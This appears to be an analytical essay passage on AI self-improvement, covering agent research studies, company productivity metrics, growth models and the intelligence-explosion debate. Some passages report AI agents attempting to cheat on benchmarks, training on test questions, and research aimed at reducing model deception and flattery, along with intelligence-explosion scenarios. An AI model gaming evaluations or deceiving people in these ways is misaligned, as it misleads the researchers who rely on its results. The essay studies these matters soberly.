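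Direct edits have a more mixed record. Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They chose where to edit by tracing where the model seemed to store such facts. But Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that this tracing was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. Knowing where something is in a network may therefore help less in changing it than one would expect.

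Some edits in the introspection experiments also succeeded. Removing the refusal pattern from Gemma3-27B made it better at detecting injections, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a single trained list of numbers raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts not used in the training. The addition was so small that it probably drew on an ability the model already had, which the researchers think ordinary training had left mostly unused. Edits of this kind could improve a model a good deal if it has many unused abilities, but the gains would stop once it was using them all.

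Gurnee and colleagues also used what they had learned to design a new type of training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Removing the related patterns from its reportable activity undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that they understood something about how the model makes decisions. The training changed the model's conduct but did not make it more intelligent.

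Networks might come to know more about their own workings because AI systems could do most of the research. Suppose a network has 10 million features, meaning patterns of activity that each stand for something, and an AI agent needs ten minutes to find out what one of them does. One agent would take 190 years, but 10,000 copies would finish in a week. This could give the weights something like the labels they lack. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest less ambitious steps, such as having a model keep a record of its own abilities and failures, or using detectors to read particular features from its activity. They warn that these would capture only part of the system, so changes based on them could damage the parts they missed.

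Labels would not show how the features work together. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, and at ten minutes a pair, the same 10,000 copies would need about 95,000 years to examine them all. The features in most pairs presumably have little to do with each other, but the agents would need a way to tell which pairs to skip. General principles of how networks organise computation would help, and they would be part of a theory of cognition.

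But an AI might not need a complete account of its workings before it could start editing them. If it knew enough to suggest 1,000 promising edits, and each took five minutes to make and test, 100 copies could try them all within an hour. This would be a form of trial and selection, in which the AI used mechanistic knowledge to propose better edits. It would be worthwhile even if most of the edits failed. Each test would give a result in minutes, whereas a full training run takes months.

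## What AI systems doing AI research show about the missing knowledge

AI systems wrote most of Anthropic's code in 2026, so that year provides a rough test of what limits AI research when code is plentiful. If a shortage of code had been holding research back, research should have sped up about as much as coding did. AI companies have published measurements of AI's share of their research, and other researchers have followed AI agents through whole projects.

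### What the companies measure

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Favaro and Clark, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's work and automatic tools produced some of the other lines. The percentage depends on which code is counted, and the company's leaders have also cited 90% or more when including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed a similar claim from 2025.

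The eightfold rise in code per engineer is also weak evidence about research. Anthropic admits that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

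In September, Anthropic published an index that covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works without people. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

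Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. "Leads" is a weaker term than it sounds, because a person has already chosen the problem and written the prompt. At level 5, an AI would have to identify the problem on its own.

In the same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with the index. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time at all and the rest had gone at its old pace, the overall speedup would have been only about 1.35 times by Amdahl's law. This calculation is crude, because AI also helped with the rest and the index may not correspond to working time.

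OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. This figure counts a day spent on a hopeless idea the same as a day spent solving a problem. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

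OpenAI also measured how often people intervened in tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. In over half of these tasks, somebody intervened at least once. An intervention could be anything from answering a question to changing the plan, and OpenAI does not report these separately. It used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

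High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That share may understate the role of planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI says more directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Anthropic likewise thinks that people still have better research taste and judgement, by which it means choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

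All these figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit if investors and customers believe their models can do research. The figures also can't show whether people still make the big decisions because AI makes them badly or because the companies want to stay in control. To find out, someone has to let an agent make those decisions.

### Carrying out a plan and changing it

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Tsinghua University, analysed 1,338 runs of PostTrainBench, the test in which agents try to improve a language model by training it further. Each agent had ten hours and one graphics chip.

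The researchers distinguish the strategy of a training experiment from its execution. The strategy is the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages. Execution is everything else, such as fixing bugs, formatting the data and choosing the size of gradient descent's steps. Suppose an agent trains a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems and the score stops rising. Trying smaller steps would change the execution, while rewarding the model for correct answers instead of showing it solutions would change the strategy.

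Let V* be the best score that any strategy could reach, V*(s<sub>1</sub>) the best score that the agent's initial strategy could reach, and V the score that the agent actually gets. For an agent that never changes its strategy,

V* − V = [V* − V*(s<sub>1</sub>)] + [V*(s<sub>1</sub>) − V]

If the best possible score is 80, the initial strategy can reach at most 60, and the agent gets 55, then better execution of that strategy can recover only 5 of the missing 25 points.

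The agents rarely changed strategy. Lim and colleagues compared 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments and found a change in 74, or 2.1%. The true rate may be higher, because they could identify where the data came from in only some experiments. But among the 1,401 pairs where they could, the source changed in only 2.7%. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code usually adjusted all the model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small set of them.

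Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution. This seems a little generous, since the researchers could verify training in only 900 of the 1,338 runs. But the agents that did train a model were often good at finding and fixing faults.

The researchers then tried to find out what the agents lacked. They had Claude Opus 4.6 train a model with 1.7 billion weights, and gave it more experience to draw on in the form of a journal of its own experiments, a library of advice condensed from about 900 documents on training software, and a second agent that examined the trained models and suggested improvements. Opus 4.6 closed 75% of the gap between the original model and the version that the model's developer had trained to follow instructions, compared with 49% without this help.

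The main agent still kept to its strategy. In the three runs the researchers checked for this, it followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On a programming test, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 rounds. The main agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and instead trained the model on worked examples 14 times. Much of the advice was repeated, so the 21 strategy suggestions it did not follow reflect only a few separate decisions.

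Both agents used the same language model, Opus 4.6. As a critic, the model could recognise that the strategy had stopped working and name a better one, but it did not act on this when it was running the project. A lack of knowledge about training does not explain this difference very well.

More thinking did not help much either. On a test of competition mathematics, about 14 million additional tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. When a person reviewed the plan before training began and asked for reinforcement learning, the agent carried out the new strategy competently. It reached its best score early, then tinkered with the strategy as it had with its own.

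Finally, the researchers took one completed run for each of three tests, went back to a point in the middle and let the agent continue under different instructions with the same remaining time:

| Instruction at the branch point | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Reconsider the strategy | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
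| Switch to a named strategy | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

An agent only asked to reconsider decided each time that its strategy was right, but one given the name of another strategy could carry it out and did better. The competition results are too small to mean anything, and the first two tests used only one run each. Lim and colleagues also chose the branch points and the new strategies after the original runs had finished, so they knew what had failed. Some of the 17-point gain in school mathematics may come from this hindsight.

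Switching training methods isn't always wise, either. Sixteen of the original PostTrainBench runs changed methods. In one, the model's win rate on a writing test roughly doubled, but in another the score fell, and 15 of the 35 changes were back to training on examples. An agent with ten hours has some reason to stick with a method that works. That reason doesn't apply to the competition mathematics run, where the agent trained on examples five times and the model still solved no problems.

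These results may already be out of date. Opus 4.6 is several versions old, and Lim and colleagues left out three newer Claude models because their results varied too much or they trained on the test questions. One run with Claude Fable 5 scored 54% on the programming test, compared with an average of 32% for Opus 4.6 without help. That score doesn't measure whether Fable 5 changes strategy more readily than Opus 4.6.

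### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

PostTrainBench gives an agent a score to raise, but much research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and rented graphics chips to answer each question. People who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if they were submissions.

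One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain type of model have shifted away from what was expected. The reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault they could not fix themselves was a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

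The agents' initial ideas were also good. Both reviewers said these resembled their own early approaches, so the agents evidently had much of the field's knowledge. They went wrong in deciding what to do with the ideas. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over about two days. It got some promising results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on shifted data tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

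The agents had mostly used small or artificial datasets, and a small test can easily miss a real effect. If only one of six ideas works, and a small test has a 60% chance of missing it, an agent that tests each idea once will probably discard the good one. The agents rarely asked whether a failed experiment was evidence against the idea or only showed a problem with the experiment, as experienced researchers learn to do.

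The agents received plenty of criticism. Separate AI reviewers read the drafts in repeated rounds of revision, and the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later considered decisive, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. They finished with more than half of the money for model access unspent. Similarly, the agent that Lim and colleagues studied received good advice about its strategy but spent its time on repairs.

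Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not simply report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or had become stuck on an early conclusion.

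Better software did not clearly solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the shifted-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, the agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a suitable set of real data. But it used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

Kirgis and colleagues also concede that progress in AI may not need research of this kind. If companies can make progress by raising scores on well-defined tasks, an agent that can't write a good NeurIPS paper might still build a better successor.

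### Where agents did better than people

Agents have beaten skilled people at several well-defined tasks. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

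Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting program is, and warns against reading them as speedups of real training. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by improving code that Google's engineers had already tuned. The comparison between Claude models is more informative because they all started from the same program. It shows a very large improvement in under a year.

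In another experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

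*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the broadest success so far. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed its own, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then posted the result for the other agents to see and started again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had tried.

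The design made cheating and narrow improvements difficult. The researchers measured each behaviour with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero. A separate program disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept a further benchmark, which the agents never saw, for the final test. A monitoring system found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 agent transcripts, and the researchers excluded those transcripts.

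The agents reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, improved results on the hidden benchmark and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Anthropic reports that this training closed 65% of the gap on the same ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A weaker AI therefore did useful work towards producing a stronger one, though the training was meant to improve the model's conduct, not its intelligence.

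Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On deception, the human ideas closed about 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%. But the human researchers could not test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents tried well over a hundred methods for most of the behaviours. The agents needed about six hours of trial and error, on average, to overtake the best human idea, so by that measure people were better at predicting what would work before testing it.

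Runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs that started from one the agents had chosen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that agents may no longer need experienced researchers to guide them. This may be true for problems like these ten, where half an hour of training shows whether an idea works, so an agent can quickly abandon a bad one. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, the agents could learn from the AI reviewers' low scores that their papers were weak, but not which other approach would work.

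### Engineering knowledge or insight into how models think

None of these successes seems to have depended on a new understanding of how models think. Speeding up a training program takes knowledge of chips and programming, and it leaves what the network learns more or less unchanged.

The work on bad behaviour comes closer, because it changes how a model decides what to say. According to Anthropic, however, the agents mostly adopted methods that researchers had already published and improved them over many rounds. For flattery, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. To produce cleaner examples, the agents adjusted the model's activations as it wrote, much as Lindsey did when he injected thoughts. This technique draws on a little mechanistic knowledge, since someone had to discover that certain patterns of activity go with certain behaviour. But the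 agents found the technique in the literature, and it can be used without knowing how the patterns work.

Flattery was also the behaviour the agents made the least progress on. They proposed 221 methods and closed 26% of the gap. They may have stuck to one strategy, as Opus 4.6 did in the Tsinghua study, even though every round began in a fresh session. Flattery might also just be hard to remove, and the published results don't distinguish these explanations.

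The methods worked on larger models, which shows that the agents had found something fairly general. But a general finding can still be only engineering knowledge, as scaling laws are.

Lim and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much engineering knowledge helps. When the researchers removed the library of advice, the share of the gap that the agent closed fell from 75% to 67%. When they removed the second agent, which examined the trained models, it fell to 57%. A good diagnosis of the latest model was therefore more useful than general advice about training. The agent could also add its own lessons to the library, but it never did. An agent that uses knowledge without adding to it does little to make the next round easier.

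The agents lacked research judgement, the ability to tell which experiment is worth running next and how much a result should change the plan. They knew the alternatives and could carry them out. The failures do not point directly to a missing theory of cognition either. Human researchers have no such theory, yet they know that a tiny experiment can't refute an idea, and they eventually give up a method that has failed five times.

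Aleksander or Allen could answer that people need judgement only because they lack a theory. If someone could have calculated in advance that rewards would teach a particular model more mathematics than worked examples would, the agent in the Tsinghua study would have had nothing to judge. This seems right, so a theory of cognition would be very valuable to AI researchers. But they don't require one, because human researchers have so far managed adequately with judgement instead. The sceptics' better point is that all the successes were improvements within existing types of design. These successes are little evidence about whether such improvements will run out.

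### Whether AI can acquire research judgement

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement in its models. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

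The researcher had done badly at these moments. At 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both sets are typical, a model would beat the researcher in more than half of all decisions only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have worked. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but it does not show that it has reached the human level.

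Anthropic also doubts that a lack of judgement would slow progress much. It argues that ideas like the transformer come years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. People could make the decisions that need judgement and leave the rest to AI. The Tsinghua study is partial evidence against this, because the agent failed to make a routine choice in training language models. Switching from worked examples to rewards made a 17-point difference, and ordinary research seems to involve many such choices.

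On the other hand, a person supplied that decision in a single instruction. If an agent needs only one sentence every few hours, a researcher could direct dozens of agents, and research would speed up a good deal even if AI never developed its own judgement. Research would then be limited by the time people have to read results. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck and that its employees have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

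AI reviewers could take over some of this work, but they may miss the same errors as the researchers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that models with the same weights and training data may make mistakes that are more alike than people's. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss only one in 1,000 if their misses were independent, but one in 10 if they all missed the same errors. The paper also argues that when developers select for work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will be those reviewers are least likely to notice.

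Where someone can define a reliable score, trying ideas and keeping those that score best can replace some of this judgement, though designing the evaluation also takes judgement. In its account of the experiment with weak supervisors, Anthropic concludes that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in AI safety research.

AI may be able to learn judgement from feedback, as it does other skills. Lim and colleagues suggest training agents on branched runs like theirs, in which one copy continues with its strategy, another switches, and the outcome shows which decision was right. This looks feasible at the scale of their experiments. If each branch takes five hours on four chips, 10,000 pairs of branches would take 400,000 chip-hours, or less than two days on 10,000 chips. An agent trained this way would probably learn to drop a failing strategy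 sooner, at least when training small models.

Examples would be much harder to collect for decisions about the largest models. A company that ran two three-month training runs side by side to settle each question would answer about four questions a year, at enormous cost. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that a new idea may be needed. Without one, an AI would have to form its judgement on small models and apply it to large ones, where some of the methods that worked before will fail.

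## Diminishing returns and compute as rival limits

Even an AI with a complete theory of cognition might not improve itself for long. Engineers have had a good theory of heat engines since the nineteenth century, and they can use it to calculate how much better an engine could get. An engine that takes in heat at 600 °C and gives it off at 30 °C can turn at most 65% of it into work, whatever its design. A theory of cognition might similarly show that AI is already close to some limit, or it might describe much better designs that take more chips to train than anyone owns.

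Recursive self-improvement could also stall because improvements become too hard to find, or because developers run out of computing power (compute) or data. A stall would therefore not prove the sceptics right that the limit is knowledge of cognition.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as a kind of investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky calls this extra thinking the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and considers the size of these returns the key issue in the debate.

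He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them arrived late. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled them every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each generation takes as well as on k, and an AI that needs a three-month training run for each generation would improve slowly even with good returns.

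Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Suppose the gain from an amount of work is only its logarithm. A million units of work then yield 6 more, and a million and six yield about 6.000003, so reinvesting achieves almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually speeds up growth, but no single system pulls far ahead. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
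- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and an AI can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favours the intelligence explosion hypothesis, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to reach *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified. The comparison is some evidence that better brains did not become exponentially harder to evolve, but researchers improve AI by a different process, so their returns could be quite different.

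Fermi knew enough about uranium to calculate which layer of bricks would start the chain reaction. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to forecast an intelligence explosion that precisely. This lack of knowledge may or may not stop an explosion from happening.

### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard model of how research gets harder, which Charles Jones published in 1995 and Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be the ability of AI systems and L the amount of research effort. Then

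growth rate of A ∝ L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of A. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because many researchers try the same ideas. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% if effort stays the same.

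As long as people do the research, growth slows down unless companies keep hiring. But suppose AI does all of it, so that L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>λ − β</sup>, and it rises if λ is larger than β. Suppose also that the first doubling of A takes a year:

| λ − β | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Time for A to grow 1,000-fold | Time for A to grow a million-fold |
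|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% higher | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | unchanged | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 13% lower | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row, A would become infinite within eight years, which can't happen, so the model must fail at some point. The model's outcome depends heavily on a small difference between two exponents. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is sensitive to small differences in the same way.

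Understanding cognition could lower β. Researchers who find improvements by trial and error use up the easy ones first. A good theory could show them where to look next, making later improvements easier to find. Such a theory could also raise λ. Ten thousand AI researchers who know why a method works can divide the open questions among themselves, but without that knowledge many may repeat the same experiments. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, AI research slows down as in the bottom row. A theory that lowered β to 0.3 would move it to the top row.

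A theory could instead make all research ten times faster without changing either exponent. Growth in the bottom row would still slow down, but A would grow 1,000-fold in two years instead of twenty, sooner than in the top row. AI could therefore advance very fast for a while even if diminishing returns were slowing its growth.

### If twice the intelligence takes four times the work

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks diminishing returns are severe enough to prevent a runaway process. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the blogger Gwern, quotes his example. Suppose it takes N² units of work to design a mind of intelligence N, and a designer of intelligence N can do N units. A designer of intelligence 2 does 2 units of work, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. The new mind has 71% of its designer's intelligence, and its successor would have an intelligence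 of about 1.19.

In Naam's example, the AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. This contradicts the N² rule, under which a team of intelligence 1 could only build a mind of intelligence 1. In a later post, he used a reader's calculations, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. If difficulty still rises with the square of intelligence, the successive minds have intelligence 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67. The gains shrink, as Naam says, but intelligence levels off at 4, four times that of the original team.

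Gwern points out that an AI never has to accept a worse successor, because it can copy itself, and the copies can work together. Ten copies of an AI of intelligence 2 would do 20 units of work in the time that one does 2, and could design a mind of intelligence 4.5. A single AI could do the same by working ten times as long. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on limiting each designer to a fixed amount of work.

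In his example, every designer also starts from nothing, whereas real developers build on earlier designs. An AI of intelligence 2 already contains 4 units of work. If it adds 2 more in a year, the total is 6, and its successor has an intelligence of 2.45. The next two successors reach 2.91 and 3.37, so intelligence rises steadily by almost half a unit a year, without an explosion. If the number of copies grew in proportion to their intelligence, total work would grow by 50% a year and intelligence by about 22%. The same N² rule applies in all these cases, so it alone does not determine whether progress stops, continues steadily or grows exponentially.

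Naam also argues more generally from computational complexity, the study of how the computing a problem needs grows with the problem's size. For some problems it grows so steeply that a computer a thousand times faster can solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern answers that these results mostly concern exact solutions to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is a famously hard problem, yet programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. AI developers likewise need only to improve on their current systems, not to build the best possible mind.

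He adds that small advantages can have large effects. According to chess ratings, a program that would beat the world's best player in 94% of games would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a good reason to take a slightly superhuman AI seriously, but it is less relevant to whether such an AI could keep building better ones.

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks such claims are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. It isn't enough to show that rapid growth is possible, or even that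 it is happening now, because rapid growth often ends. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are taken. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, but chips kept improving at the rate of Moore's law, a doubling about every two years, because companies spent far more on research.

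The chip example is less discouraging for self-improvement than it looks. In those 43 years, a doubling every two years would have made chips about three million times better, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose only 18-fold. In the growth model, this makes λ about five times β. Progress would have accelerated enormously if better chips had supplied chip research in proportion to their power. It didn't, because making a chip faster doesn't enable it to do chip research. AI might be different, since a better AI can be a better AI researcher.

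Thorstad is right that a trend over a few years can't support a forecast over many orders of magnitude. But an acceleration would not have to continue that far to matter. Ten doublings in a year or two would change the world, even if growth then levelled off, as population growth has.

He also asks what it would mean for AI's intelligence to double every two years for fifty years, growing by a factor of 33 million. Computing power has grown about that much, but nobody would say that computers' intelligence has in any ordinary sense. If ability rises much more slowly than computing power, an explosion in computing power could lead to fairly modest gains in ability.

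### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone cannot increase it without limit. A brilliant person raised alone in the jungle, for example, would achieve little. It took billions of people, with their books and tools, to develop AI, and Chollet expected that no single AI could design a better one, just as no single person can. He also held that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in AI design.

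In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Yudkowsky answered that much of Chollet's argument would also prove that humans can't be far more capable than chimpanzees, who depend on their environment too. He also gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which in three days of playing against itself surpassed everything people had learned about Go over many centuries, so a single system can sometimes outdo a civilisation. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and an AI could play millions of games in those three days, which it could not do with training runs that take three months each.

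Chollet argued more generally that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. He noted that science has vastly more researchers than before, but that physics did not make more progress from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950. The growth model predicts this pattern when ideas get harder to find. Yudkowsky broadly accepted the observation about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hold back a unified AI. He offered little evidence for this explanation, and that kind of bureaucracy seems less likely to explain the fall in chip research productivity, since the chip industry met its targets for decades.

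When Chollet claimed that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially in practice, Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy. The economy has grown exponentially, but its population and capital were growing too, so its growth doesn't show that a system can keep growing exponentially when its other inputs are fixed.

Yudkowsky also guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains 1,000-fold might make progress only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. He thought that giving today's researchers computers that were 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. In the growth model, the first guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. On his figures, then, progress would accelerate only if β were below 0.57, though a 50-fold speedup would be dramatic in any case.

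### Compute for experiments

AI researchers use most of their computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. If AI makes research labour plentiful but the number of chips stays the same, the new researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

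How much this slows research depends on whether labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, each input is useless without a matching amount of the other, and when it is high, one can easily stand in for the other. Suppose the two start out equally important and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000, with no more compute:

| σ | Increase in research output |
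|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their basic model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so compute would not prevent an explosion. Their second model assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. It puts σ at about 0, which implies that compute would prevent an explosion. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to settle which model is right.

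Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict how large systems behave. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small networks and may learn to extrapolate more. If a theory could predict the outcome of a three-month training run from a one-hour experiment, each chip could run about 2,000 times as many tests. A better understanding of cognition may therefore ease a shortage of compute.

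Some compute limits would remain even with perfect knowledge. Researchers have found that many past improvements in algorithms help large networks far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. In that case, an AI could know exactly how to build a better mind and still have to wait for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that algorithms may work this way because developers expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements that don't need more of it, and might find them.

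Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year so far, chips have delivered about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms have needed about a third as much computing for the same result. Together, these trends have increased effective compute roughly tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of this growth comes from more and better chips, so AI progress could slow a lot if only the algorithms improved.

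More capable AI could also earn the money to buy more chips, which could keep self-improvement going if better algorithms alone could not. But factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, and in the United States local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An intelligence explosion that depended on new construction would be much slower than the one Yudkowsky described.

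### Data and experience

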